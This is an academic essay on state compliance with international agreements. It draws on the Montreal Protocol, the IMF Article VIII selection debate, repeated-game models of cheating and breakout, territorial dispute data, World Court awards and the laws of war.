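The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the kind of treaty the managerial school favours most. It required industrial countries to cut, and later end, their production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam.

The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol in 1988. Russia took over its obligations and ratified a stricter version in January 1992. Members can speed up the timetable without a new ratification, and later that year they set a deadline of 1 January 1996 for phasing out several ozone-depleting chemicals. Russia met its targets through 1995, but Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition* that it did so because its industry had collapsed, and that its factories still depended on the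 chemicals.

Russia warned the other members in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine made a joint statement to the same effect. The protocol's ten-member compliance committee treated the statement as a voluntary report of a coming breach. Bulgaria and Russia were on the committee at the time, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995).

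Russia wanted up to five extra years, money, and no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union had ratified the original protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond anyone's control. Werksman thinks Russia made these arguments to win sympathy rather than to escape the treaty. A technical panel observed that doing nothing might drive Russian companies out of business, which would end the use of the chemicals sooner but eliminate thousands of jobs in the region.

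In December 1995 the members refused Russia a formal extension but in effect accepted that it would be late. Under UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, Russia could keep exporting the chemicals to industrial countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it prevented resale abroad. The members recommended foreign aid, to be paid only if Russia submitted annual reports and answered the committee's questions satisfactorily. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the meeting declared a consensus anyway.

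The protocol's own fund served only developing countries, so Russia didn't qualify. For this reason, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, opened a programme for former communist countries in 1995, according to a GEF evaluation. The GEF released Russia's money in stages, and the second stage depended on Russia's answers to the committee.

In 1996 the members confirmed the breach in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* and kept the aid conditional. Russia began to control its exports that July, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*. Its consumption of CFCs, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, fell from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996. In 1998 ten donors pledged $19 million to pay Russian producers to close, in addition to $10 million from the GEF, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*.

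That year, in UNEP's *Decision X/26*, the members agreed to treat Russia as a party in good standing while it kept to a new schedule, which required it to stop producing CFCs by June 2000. They warned that they might restrict trade if it failed. Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, then stopped making CFCs on 20 December 2000, almost five years after the treaty's deadline, according to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*. Data for 2001, cited in UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*, confirmed that it had stopped producing and using the chemicals in question.

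### The missing CFC-11

All countries were due to stop making CFCs by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, a scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments reported almost no production. The pattern of the measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

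The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese makers of insulating foam, many of whom admitted to using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

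In November 2018 the members of the protocol asked their scientific panels to investigate and, without naming China, told all countries to make sure the ban held. China inspected its foam makers and closed illegal workshops. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to about their level before the rise, according to research published in *Nature* in 2021.

The timing suggests that exposure and the Chinese crackdown caused the fall. This supports the managerial claim that openness improves compliance, but money had not been enough, since production restarted after the protocol's fund had helped China close its CFC plants. The breach was revealed by air samples, which no government could falsify by submitting a false report.

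### Good management or low stakes?

Management probably contributed less to Russia's return to compliance than the sequence of decisions suggests. Russian output of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from about 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998, according to the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substances Consumption Phase-out Project*. Most of that fall came from the economic slump, before donors paid to close the plants. Still, a recovering industry might have raised its output again, as some Chinese producers later did, and the closures made that harder.

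The members also pressed Russia to comply. Aid depended on Russia's reports, and Russia would have risked losing valuable export markets if it had left the protocol. Werksman emphasises this interplay between coercion and assistance. Advocates of enforcement can therefore claim part of the success, though the members never carried out their threat of wider trade measures.

Low stakes can't be the whole explanation either, since the Soviet Union cheated on whaling even though the stakes were low. It would have gotten only blame for admitting its true catches. Russia, by contrast, had a reason to report that it would miss the ozone deadline, because it could expect money and patience in return.

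The low stakes made Russia's breach easier to remedy. The aid came to tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that Russia had no strong interest in continuing to make CFCs. The delay would give no country a military advantage, so the other members could wait five years for Russia to comply. Under a treaty on missile defences, a five-year delay might itself be the breakout that the other side feared.

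## The view that enforcement and selection decide what is kept

Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has played little part in this, but they deny that punishment is therefore unimportant. They compare this inference to that of a school board member who decides that rehearsals are a waste of money because orchestras make few mistakes both in her district, which cut rehearsals, and in one that did not. The orchestras that rehearsed less may have switched to easier music. Similarly, they argue, states may comply without the threat of punishment because their treaties ask little of them.

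Governments also seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. High compliance that arises this way is a selection effect, so counting breaches of undemanding treaties can't show whether demanding ones would need a threat of punishment.

This argument is about depth, and it is relevant to salience only where salience means stakes. A treaty can be shallow even when the stakes are very high.

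### Shallow agreements

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement that froze the number of their land-based nuclear missile launchers. The United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish the ones it had begun. Downs and colleagues estimate that the next agreement, signed in 1979, would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Both governments could have complied fully while carrying out most of their existing plans.

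The treaties at the end of the Cold War were much deeper. One eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and the START treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither set out any punishment for cheating, so they look like counterexamples. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was disappearing, and that nobody would measure NATO's achievements by comparing wartime Germany with postwar Germany. This answer fits START, signed in 1991, better than the missile treaty, signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

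Their best evidence comes from trade, where the rules became more demanding over several decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a case could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. In the 1990s governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers. At the same time they created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings took effect unless every member objected. If punishment made no difference, it is hard to see why governments strengthened it just as they were promising more. (The stronger system didn't last. By the end of 2019 the United States had blocked so many appointments of appeal judges that a losing government could stall a ruling by appealing.)

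Governments may also keep penalties weak on purpose. Simmons describes a model by Downs and Rocke in which governments cannot know which industries will demand protection. A government that might have to break a trade rule in the next recession prefers penalties that discourage constant cheating but leave room for an occasional lapse. On this account, weak penalties are evidence that governments feared facing stronger ones, not that stronger ones would be useless.

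Downs and colleagues also think that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still concentrate on enforcement because policymakers know something about how to use it and much less about how to change another country's preferences.

### Does signing a treaty change anything?

To test for a selection effect, researchers have to separate the effect of a treaty from the characteristics of the states that sign it. Political scientists have debated this problem in detail for Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for imports and other current dealings with foreigners. For example, a textile firm that needs dollars to buy cotton must be able to get them. The promise is hardest to keep when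 foreign currency runs short, because that is when a government most wants to ration it. Many members of the Fund went for decades without accepting the article, so researchers can compare them with members that had accepted it.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting payments makes it harder for a government to restrict them later. The Fund neither rewards governments for signing nor punishes them for staying out, but a government that breaks its promise loses credibility with markets. In her data, which cover up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly records and non-signatories in 76 percent. After allowing for measurable differences between the countries, she estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

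von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, doubted that the treaty deserved credit even for this smaller gap. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug. The sick would take it and the healthy would not, so a comparison of the two groups would reveal little about the drug. The Fund makes matters worse by urging countries to sign once they have already lifted most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signature. In those years they behaved much like countries that had already signed.

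von Stein then used a statistical model designed to allow for traits that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She concluded that the treaty had little power of its own to constrain governments.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that doesn't intend to comply has little reason to sign, so signatories will differ from non-signatories. But a government that has signed has staked its reputation, and will try harder to avoid restrictions in a bad year than a similar government that never signed. Some countries may have lifted their restrictions early because they were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty caused part of the improvement that came before they signed.

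Simmons and Hopkins also found faults in von Stein's statistics. One variable in her model marked the years after a country had signed, which nearly revealed the outcome the model was supposed to predict. As a result, the model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 99.9999 percent, and Simmons and Hopkins argued that estimates from such a model are unreliable. They put her estimate of the treaty's effect at 13 points, which is still substantial. They traced most of the difference from 27 points to other choices, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restrictions. When they held those choices fixed, allowing for selection lowered the estimate by only about four points.

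Finally, Simmons and Hopkins matched signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and found an effect close to the original one. Matching accounts only for traits that researchers can measure, so hidden differences could still explain part of that effect. The evidence suggests that signing made restrictions perhaps 10 to 27 percentage points less likely in countries that had imposed them recently. The raw gap between signatories and non-signatories was 50 points, so selection probably explains a good deal of it.

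Applying either result to security treaties would be risky. Investors who lose faith in a currency promise can protect themselves by moving their money at once. When a state cheats on an arms treaty, other governments must decide whether to respond, and responding often does them considerable harm. Disputes over land, rivers and seas raise the same statistical problem, which Mitchell and Hensel address with a selection model.

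### Compliance as a repeated game

Downs and colleagues claim that deeper agreements need heavier punishment, while realists claim that agreements fail when the stakes are high. A simple game shows that these are different claims.

Suppose that two states agree to limit a weapon. Each year, each of them either complies or cheats, with the following payoffs:

- T is what a state gets by cheating while the other complies.
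- R is what each gets when both comply.
- P is what each gets when both cheat.

A state's payoff is T if it cheats while the other complies, R if both comply, and P if both cheat. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. A state that complies while the other cheats does worst. Game theorists call this the Prisoners' Dilemma, because each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both complied than if both cheated. I will use T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1.

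If the states deal with each other only once, both cheat. If they expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely, each can threaten to cheat forever if the other cheats once. Whether the threat works depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values the future. A payoff of 1 next year is worth δ today, a payoff of 1 the year after is worth δ², and so on. Leaders who expect to lose office soon might have a low δ.

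A state that always complies gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T this year and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance therefore pays if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. States that value next year at half of this year or more will comply.

Multiplying every payoff by the stakes, k, changes the threshold to (kT − kR)/(kT − kP), and k cancels. If a treaty matters a hundred times more, cheating brings a hundred times the gain, but losing the treaty also hurts a hundred times as much. High stakes alone therefore don't make a breach more likely.

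Depth, by contrast, changes the payoffs unevenly. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. As the agreed cut grew, the temptation to cheat rose faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of a two-period trade war was enough to enforce a 5 percent cut. With δ at 0.95, even the threat of a permanent trade war could not enforce a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but in general an agreement can be hard to enforce because it requires large changes, even if its subject is minor.

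### Reputation and the stakes

The claim that states keep minor agreements and break major ones returns if a breach also carries a cost that is the same for every treaty. Suppose that a state caught cheating on anything loses goodwill worth c in its other dealings. It then complies if

k(T − R) ≤ kδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) + c.

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. The right side is the future cooperation that the state loses under the treaty, plus the damage to its reputation elsewhere. With c = 2, the sums come out as follows:

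| Stakes (k) | Gain from cheating | Loss when δ = 0.4 | Loss when δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 | 20 |

An impatient state, with δ = 0.4, keeps agreements up to k = 3 and breaks the rest. A more patient state, with δ = 0.6, keeps them at any stakes, because losing the treaty is enough to deter it even without a loss of reputation. Doubling c would raise the impatient state's limit to 6 but wouldn't remove it. In this model, the stakes matter only for states too impatient to be deterred by the loss of the treaty alone.

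A fixed cost of complying has the opposite effect. Suppose that reputation plays no part and that inspectors and paperwork cost a state 0.8 a year whatever the stakes. With δ = 0.6, the state complies only if k is at least 2, so the minor agreements fail. This is roughly the position of the weak governments described by the managerial school, which can't afford to carry out their promises.

### Does a bad reputation spread to other issues?

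The cost c exists only if breaching an agreement on one issue makes others trust a state less on other issues. Many scholars besides Guzman rely on this assumption, and Simmons calls reputation the central mechanism in theories that explain agreements by the problems they solve. However, reputation costs are hard to observe because leaders avoid actions that would cause them.

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) used survey experiments instead, with 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans. The Americans read about an imaginary treaty in which South Korea had promised not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that it had kept the promise, and others that it had broken it by mistreating captured North Korean special forces. Both groups then considered a new treaty to protect historical monuments in wartime. Those who had read about the breach thought South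 Korea 23.3 percentage points less likely to keep the new treaty than the others did.

Other respondents read about the breach but considered a different new treaty. Americans were least confident about another treaty on prisoners. They were 4.7 points more confident about the monuments treaty, and a further 10 points more confident about a treaty on tariffs. The breach apparently did less damage to confidence when the new treaty's subject was less related to that of the broken one.

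The South Koreans predicted that Americans would see a breach as doing the most harm to South Korea's credibility on prisoners, but they made no clear distinction between monuments and tariffs. They seem to have overestimated how far a bad reputation spreads. Their worry could still restrain a government that listens to its voters, if the breach is public enough for voters to hear about it.

The tariff result is less certain than the monuments result, because no respondents judged a tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had complied. Americans may expect any government to be more likely to keep a promise about tariffs than one about prisoners. Many respondents wrote that they saw the issues as separate, which is some evidence against this explanation. The experiment also involved two close allies, and citizens may judge differently from the officials who negotiate treaties.

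If the finding holds more widely, c is probably small for unrelated issues, and most of the damage falls on cooperation in the same field. That damage would be larger when the field matters more to the state, so it would grow with k and the stakes would largely cancel again. This is only an inference, because the experiment did not vary the stakes.

### Hidden cheating and breakout

So far the other side has discovered cheating after one year. If the cheating stays hidden for m years, the cheater collects T in each of them before the payoff drops to P. Compliance then requires

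δ^m ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold is still 0.5. A state with δ = 0.8 will comply if the delay is three years (0.8³ = 0.512) but not if it is four (0.8⁴ = 0.41). A state with δ = 0.95 would comply even with a delay of thirteen years. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) derives the same condition for a game in continuous time. He notes that no state would gain from cheating if others could detect and respond to it instantly.

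Oil tankers are a good example of how much detection can matter when the stakes barely change. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water, which an inspector can check in port, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule made cheating easier to see and easier to punish, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

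The stakes also cancel out of the condition for delay, but they may affect how long cheating takes to detect. Governments hide weapons more carefully than shipowners hide the tanks on their ships, and are less willing to let foreigners inspect them. High-stakes agreements could then fail more often because cheating goes undetected for longer.

Early detection is useful only if the other side can still respond. Let B be what the cheater gets in each year after the discovery. In the ordinary game B equals P, because the other side cheats back and both are worse off. In a breakout B is higher, because the cheater's advantage lasts. Compliance now requires

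R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δB.

The right side is a weighted average of T and B, and T is always larger than R. If B is at least as large as R, the average is larger than R, and the state does not comply however patient it is. A partial advantage, with B below R, raises the minimum δ needed for compliance but does not make compliance impossible. With B = 2, the state complies only if δ is at least 0.67, and with B = 2.5 only if it is at least 0.8.

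Patience can even give a state more reason to cheat. If B = 4, the cheater ends up better off than under the treaty, and a state that cares more about the future values that lasting advantage more.

Reputation can still protect small agreements from breakout. With B = 3 and c = 2, a state that cheats gains 2k and loses 2 in reputation, so it complies only up to k = 1. This version of the game best fits the realist argument, because patience no longer helps and, as the stakes rise, the gain from cheating soon exceeds the fixed reputational loss. It applies only if a cheater can win a lasting advantage, which is probably uncommon between large nuclear powers because a few surviving missiles could still destroy the cheater's cities.

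### Which assumptions matter most

The stakes cancel because the game assumes that gains and losses grow in step and that δ, the weight a government puts on future payoffs, stays the same. The second assumption looks doubtful for governments in danger of losing power. A ruler who may be overthrown next month has little reason to value cooperation ten years from now. If an issue that threatens a regime lowers its δ from 0.6 to 0.4, a treaty that would have been self-enforcing no longer is. Weiss and Wallace's account of insecure authoritarian governments gives some reason to expect such a drop, though an insecure government might also avoid a breach that could provoke a stronger rival.

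The payoffs in the game also stay fixed, whereas Goldsmith and Posner expect breaches when power or interests shift. A state that grows much stronger may find that R no longer compares well with what it could gain by cheating.

Permanent punishment is another strong assumption. After a breach, both sides would be better off if they resumed compliance, so the victim has a reason to forgive. But temporary punishment can also deter cheating. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, one year of punishment deters no state, but two years deter any state with δ of about 0.62 or more. Downs and colleagues stress that the cheater must lose at least as much from punishment as it gained, but that this loss need not match the harm to the victim.

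Breaches are harder to punish when a treaty has many parties. A country that responds to one member's cheating by abandoning a pollution treaty also hurts all the members that complied. A rule that punished every breach severely would wreck treaties over accidents and misunderstandings, which the managerial school thinks are the most common kind of breach.

### Bargaining before enforcement

In most of these cases, patient states comply more. Fearon argues that patience also makes agreements harder to reach. States can usually choose among many possible treaties and disagree about which is best, so they have to settle the terms before there is anything to enforce.

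He models the bargaining as a contest of endurance over two possible deals. Each state prefers a different one, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. If the treaty will last a long time, getting the preferred deal matters more, so both sides hold out for longer.

In one of his examples, the better deal is worth a fifth more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change), the states have a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years. Multiplying every payoff by k again leaves the delay unchanged, because the delay depends on how much the two deals differ relative to the loss from having no deal.

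Fearon admits that the result is less certain when states can offer compromises between the two deals, because theories of bargaining then give conflicting answers. Compromise also helps with enforcement. Suppose that one state gets 4 from mutual compliance and the other gets 2, instead of the 3 each would get under an equal treaty. With T and P unchanged, the favoured state complies if δ is at least 0.25, but the other complies only if δ is at least 0.75. A government that bargains for too large a share may therefore end up with a treaty that the other state will break.

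The model also implies a selection effect. If states expect that nobody could detect or punish cheating, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to monitor a future agreement, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Researchers who study serious negotiations will therefore find that governments argued mostly about terms and seldom worried about cheating. A study of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn found this, and Chayes and Chayes report much the same about treaties in general. Fearon suggests following a whole issue over time, such as American-Soviet arms control in the 1950s and 1960s, to see whether fear of cheating prevented agreements. A count of broken treaties leaves out agreements that governments never signed because they feared cheating, and those are probably most common where cheating is easy to hide or could bring a lasting advantage.

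## Does compliance fall as the stakes rise?

The Issue Correlates of War project comes close to following Fearon's advice. Its researchers list disputes between states over land, rivers and seas, whether or not the two sides signed an agreement, and record what the governments did about each one. Mitchell and Hensel used these data in *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements* (2007), one of the most direct tests of whether states keep their agreements less often as the stakes rise. They use "salience" to mean stakes, not public attention.

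### Disputes over land, rivers and seas

A dispute enters the data only if an official representative of one government openly claims land that another holds or claims, or contests the use of a particular river or stretch of sea. Hensel and colleagues adopted this rule partly to avoid circular reasoning. Without it, a researcher could decide that every war was about territory because armies try to capture it. Private campaigns don't count. Some people want a Greater Albania, for example, but the researchers saw no credible evidence that the Albanian government does.

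Hensel and colleagues describe a version of the data with 244 disputes, of which 122 concern land, 86 the sea and 36 rivers. Mitchell and Hensel studied all three types in the Americas.

To measure the stakes, the researchers ask six yes-or-no questions of each government. For land, the questions are whether:

- the state claims the land as part of its homeland rather than as a colony;
- the land is on the mainland rather than an offshore island;
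- the state has governed it within the past two centuries;
- people believe it contains valuable resources;
- its location has military or economic value;
- the state bases its claim on ethnic, religious or other ties of identity.

Each yes adds a point, and adding the two governments' points gives the dispute a score from 0 to 12. Suppose two countries dispute a mainland valley with a copper mine and a mountain pass that armies could use. Both call it homeland and both have governed it at some point since 1850, but only one bases its claim on the people who live there. That country scores six and the other scores five, so the dispute scores 11. An empty offshore island without resources or military value would score 3 if both countries called it homeland but only one had ever governed it.

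The questions differ for water. The river questions cover shipping, irrigation, hydroelectric power, fishing or similar industries, the number of people the river serves and whether it runs through the homeland. The sea questions include fish, oil, strategic location and any connection to a dispute over land.

Hensel and colleagues warn that scores cannot be compared across types of dispute, so a river dispute that scores seven is not necessarily more important than a land dispute that scores six. The sum also hides differences between the two governments. A dispute that matters in all six ways to one government and in none to the other scores six, the same as a dispute that matters in three ways to each. The score leaves out some stakes too, such as whether a government would lose power if it gave way, which is what Weiss and Wallace mean by centrality.

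### How often the two sides agreed and complied

Mitchell and Hensel studied attempts to settle these disputes peacefully, such as a round of talks, mediation or a court case. An attempt can fail because the two governments don't reach an agreement, or because they reach one and don't carry it out. An agreement counts as kept only if both sides carry it out.

As the stakes score rises from its lowest to its highest value, the predicted chance of agreement falls from 0.696 to 0.266, and the predicted chance of compliance falls from 0.571 to 0.147.

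The size of the drop in compliance depends on whether the compliance figures, 57 and 15 percent, are shares of all attempts or only of the agreements reached. About 70 of every 100 attempts at the lowest stakes end in agreement, compared with about 27 of every 100 at the highest. If the figures are shares of all attempts, states keep 57 of the 70 low-stakes agreements and 15 of the 27 high-stakes ones, or roughly 82 and 55 percent. If they are shares of agreements, compliance falls from 57 to 15 percent. Either way, states keep high-stakes agreements less often, but on the first reading they still keep more than half of them.

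These figures also understate how reliable individual governments are, because one party's default is enough to break an agreement. If two governments each kept their side 76 percent of the time, independently of each other, both would do so only 58 percent of the time.

A low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that important disputes stay unsettled, since two governments might fail four times and then sign a border treaty that lasts for a century. Hensel and colleagues expected governments to try harder to settle important disputes, even though any given round of talks might have little chance of success, and their totals fit this. Land disputes produced about 5.3 peaceful attempts for each pair of disputing states, sea disputes 3.4 and river disputes 2.3. Disputes that scored higher for importance also led to more threats and uses of force, from about one for every hundred years of dispute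 at the bottom of the scale to about five at the top.

### What the two-stage model settles about selection

If Mitchell and Hensel had looked only at signed agreements, they would have faced the same problem as in the debate over the International Monetary Fund. Neighbours that trust each other are probably more likely both to sign an agreement and to keep it, but nobody has a good measure of trust. When the stakes are high, perhaps only the neighbours that trust each other most manage to sign. A simple comparison of high-stakes and low-stakes agreements would then understate how much high stakes reduce compliance.

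Their statistical model therefore has two linked stages. The first estimates the chance that an attempt ends in agreement, using all the attempts, including those that failed. The second estimates the chance of compliance, allowing for hidden traits such as trust that may affect both signing and compliance. Such models work best with a variable that affects whether states sign but not whether they comply. These variables are hard to find in diplomacy, because almost anything that helps two governments agree could also help them keep their word. Without one, the correction depends heavily on an assumption about how the hidden traits are distributed.

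Even if the correction works perfectly, it covers only the step from talks to signature, and governments also choose which disputes to talk about. The model also doesn't measure depth, which is central to the argument of Downs and colleagues. The settlement attempts in the wider data range from talks on a whole dispute to talks on how to negotiate later. A promise to send a dispute to an arbitrator is much easier to keep than a promise to hand over a province. If high-stakes agreements demand more, some of the fall in compliance is due to depth rather than the stakes.

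Mitchell and Hensel's evidence still supports the middle version of the claim, that compliance falls as the stakes rise, more directly than any list of famous treaties does. This is because they compare disputes of the same kind, in one region, using a measure of stakes that does not depend on whether anyone complied. But their result covers only disputes in which two states compete for the same thing, and these are harder to settle than a shared problem such as air safety.

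The article is mainly about what international institutions can do about this. When an institution settled a dispute with a binding decision, the predicted chance of compliance reached 85.4 percent, but that estimate comes from only nine cases. If states had complied in eight of nine cases, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 52 percent to almost 100.

### Awards of the World Court

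For more evidence on binding decisions, Mitchell and Hensel looked at every award on land, rivers or seas by the International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, and by the court that preceded it. Their article gives the rate of acceptance as 93 percent. The case list that accompanies it, Mitchell and Hensel's *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (2007), gives slightly different figures:

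| Subject | Awards | Both complied | Both complied after a further case | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 16 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Sea | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Rivers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

By May 2007, both sides had complied with 25 of the 29 awards (86 percent) without going back to court, and with 28 (97 percent) in the end. The exception was a 1997 ruling on a dam project on the Danube. The court found that Hungary had unlawfully withdrawn from an agreement to build the dams and that Slovakia had unlawfully gone ahead with its own version. Ten years later, the two countries were still negotiating how to carry out the ruling. Both countries were democracies, while all nine awards between two undemocratic governments ended in compliance.

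This looks like the reverse of the core-interest view, since land, usually the most explosive subject, has the best record. Some of the stakes were real. Libya and Chad had fought a war over the Aozou Strip, a stretch of desert on their border, and Libya withdrew its troops within months of losing the case in 1994. (It had already lost most of the fighting by 1987.)

However, the comparison is unfair because the World Court can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its authority, and fewer than two in five members of the United Nations accept it in advance. Mitchell and Hensel's list leaves out six cases that the court could not hear, including Greece's case against Turkey over the Aegean Sea and Britain's cases against Argentina and Chile over Antarctica. The figures therefore exclude the governments least willing to lose a dispute. There are also only three river cases, which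 is too few for a useful comparison.

Some of the coding is also generous. Mitchell and Hensel count both Britain and Iceland as having complied with a 1974 court ruling that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British trawlers from a wide zone around its coast. But Iceland had refused to take part in the case, and the following year it claimed an even wider zone, which led to another confrontation with the British navy. Mitchell and Hensel also count Thailand as having complied with a 1962 award that gave the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia. Thailand did withdraw, but Thai and Cambodian troops clashed near the temple in 2008, a year after the list ends.

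So the list is good evidence that governments which agree to go to court usually accept the result, even in land disputes. It provides little evidence on whether compliance falls as the stakes rise, because it sorts disputes by subject and does not rate how much each one mattered.

### Which laws of war armies obey

A government rarely has a stronger reason to break a promise than in war, so the laws of war are a useful test. The political scientist James Morrow has done the main statistical work on them. Morrow and Jo (2006) introduced the data in *Compliance with the Laws of War*. The data cover every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to *Gaming the Laws of War*, The New Rambler's review of Morrow's later book. Morrow and Jo split each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War, and scored each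 side separately on nine subjects.

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of that book, rates compliance as full, high, low or none. A side that often commits major violations gets the lowest rating. Morrow estimated how far compliance depended on the subject, the enemy's conduct, ratification, the type of government, relative power and the intensity of the war.

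The subject mattered most. The table below ranks eight of the subjects from best to worst average compliance and lists, for each, the lowest-ranking person who can usually break the rules.

| Rank | Subject | Who can break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical and biological weapons | The high command, which has to issue them |
| 2 | Armistices and ceasefires | A local commander |
| 3 | Conduct on the high seas | A ship's captain |
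| 4 | Aerial bombing | A pilot |
| 5 | Cultural property | Any soldier |
| 6 | Treatment of the wounded | Any soldier |
| 7 | Prisoners of war | Any soldier |
| 8 | Treatment of civilians | Any soldier |

Expected compliance is about one level lower at the bottom of the table than at the top, for instance low instead of high. Morrow attributes the order to how easily individuals can break the rules against their government's wishes. A soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, but he can't fire a gas shell unless he has been issued one. When individuals can break a rule, the enemy can't easily tell one soldier's crime from a change of policy. It may retaliate for a lapse of discipline, and both sides may then abandon the rule.

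The core-interest view does little to explain this pattern. A war is equally important whichever rule is at issue, so its importance cannot explain why two enemies keep the rule on gas and break the one on prisoners. The ban on chemical weapons also has the best record, even though those weapons could in principle decide a battle. The result could support the managerial school, since an army's failure to train and discipline its soldiers is a problem of capacity.

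The difficulty of controlling soldiers seems to explain why some rules have worse records than others, but governments commit the worst violations on purpose. When individuals were responsible for the violations, their side's overall compliance was still high in about two-thirds of cases. When the violations were state policy, compliance was low or absent in nearly three-fifths of cases.

Morrow's closest measure of stakes is the intensity of the war, measured by battle deaths per thousand people in the country before the war. Compliance was worse in more intense wars. The effect was noticeable, about as large as that of losing the war but smaller than that of the subject of the rules. This fits the middle version of the claim, although battle deaths are an imperfect measure of stakes because some of them may result from broken rules. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the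 American military academy at West Point, notes that some scholars also think the level of threat affects how far democratic institutions improve compliance.

When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, the enemy's behaviour mattered almost as much as the subject. If the enemy's compliance dropped from full to none, a side's own compliance fell by about one level. On the four subjects at the top of the table, both sides complied fully in 59 of 104 cases (57 percent) where both had ratified, compared with 44 of 119 (37 percent) where neither had. Some of this gap could be a selection effect, the same problem raised in the debate over the International Monetary Fund. Ratification by itself improved the conduct of democracies but not that of other governments, as Morrow also reports in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*.

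Morrow also checked whether a breach on one subject led the enemy to retaliate on another, for instance by bombing cities because its prisoners had been starved, and found little sign of it. Only five of 28 possible links between subjects were statistically significant at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about three. In repeated-game terms, states seem to punish a breach of one law of war mainly by breaking that same law.

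This design compares like with like better than most, because the same two enemies face several rules in the same war, so differences between countries and periods largely drop out. The main weakness is that a side may obey a rule simply because it has no means of breaking it. Many armies never had chemical weapons. Morrow points out that North Korea, whose cities were heavily bombed during the Korean War, had no real ability to bomb its enemies in return. Counting such cases as compliance makes a rule look stronger than it is, and this probably affects the rule on chemical weapons most. Britain and Germany both had gas in the First World War, and both used it on a huge scale.

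### Alliance promises in war

An alliance promise can commit a government to go to war for another country, so the stakes are usually high. Early work suggested that allies kept only about a quarter of these promises when war came. Leeds, Long and Mitchell argued in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) that this estimate was unfair, since many alliances cover only certain enemies or regions and many require an ally only to stay neutral. When they compared each ally's conduct with what the treaty required, the figure rose to about 75 percent.

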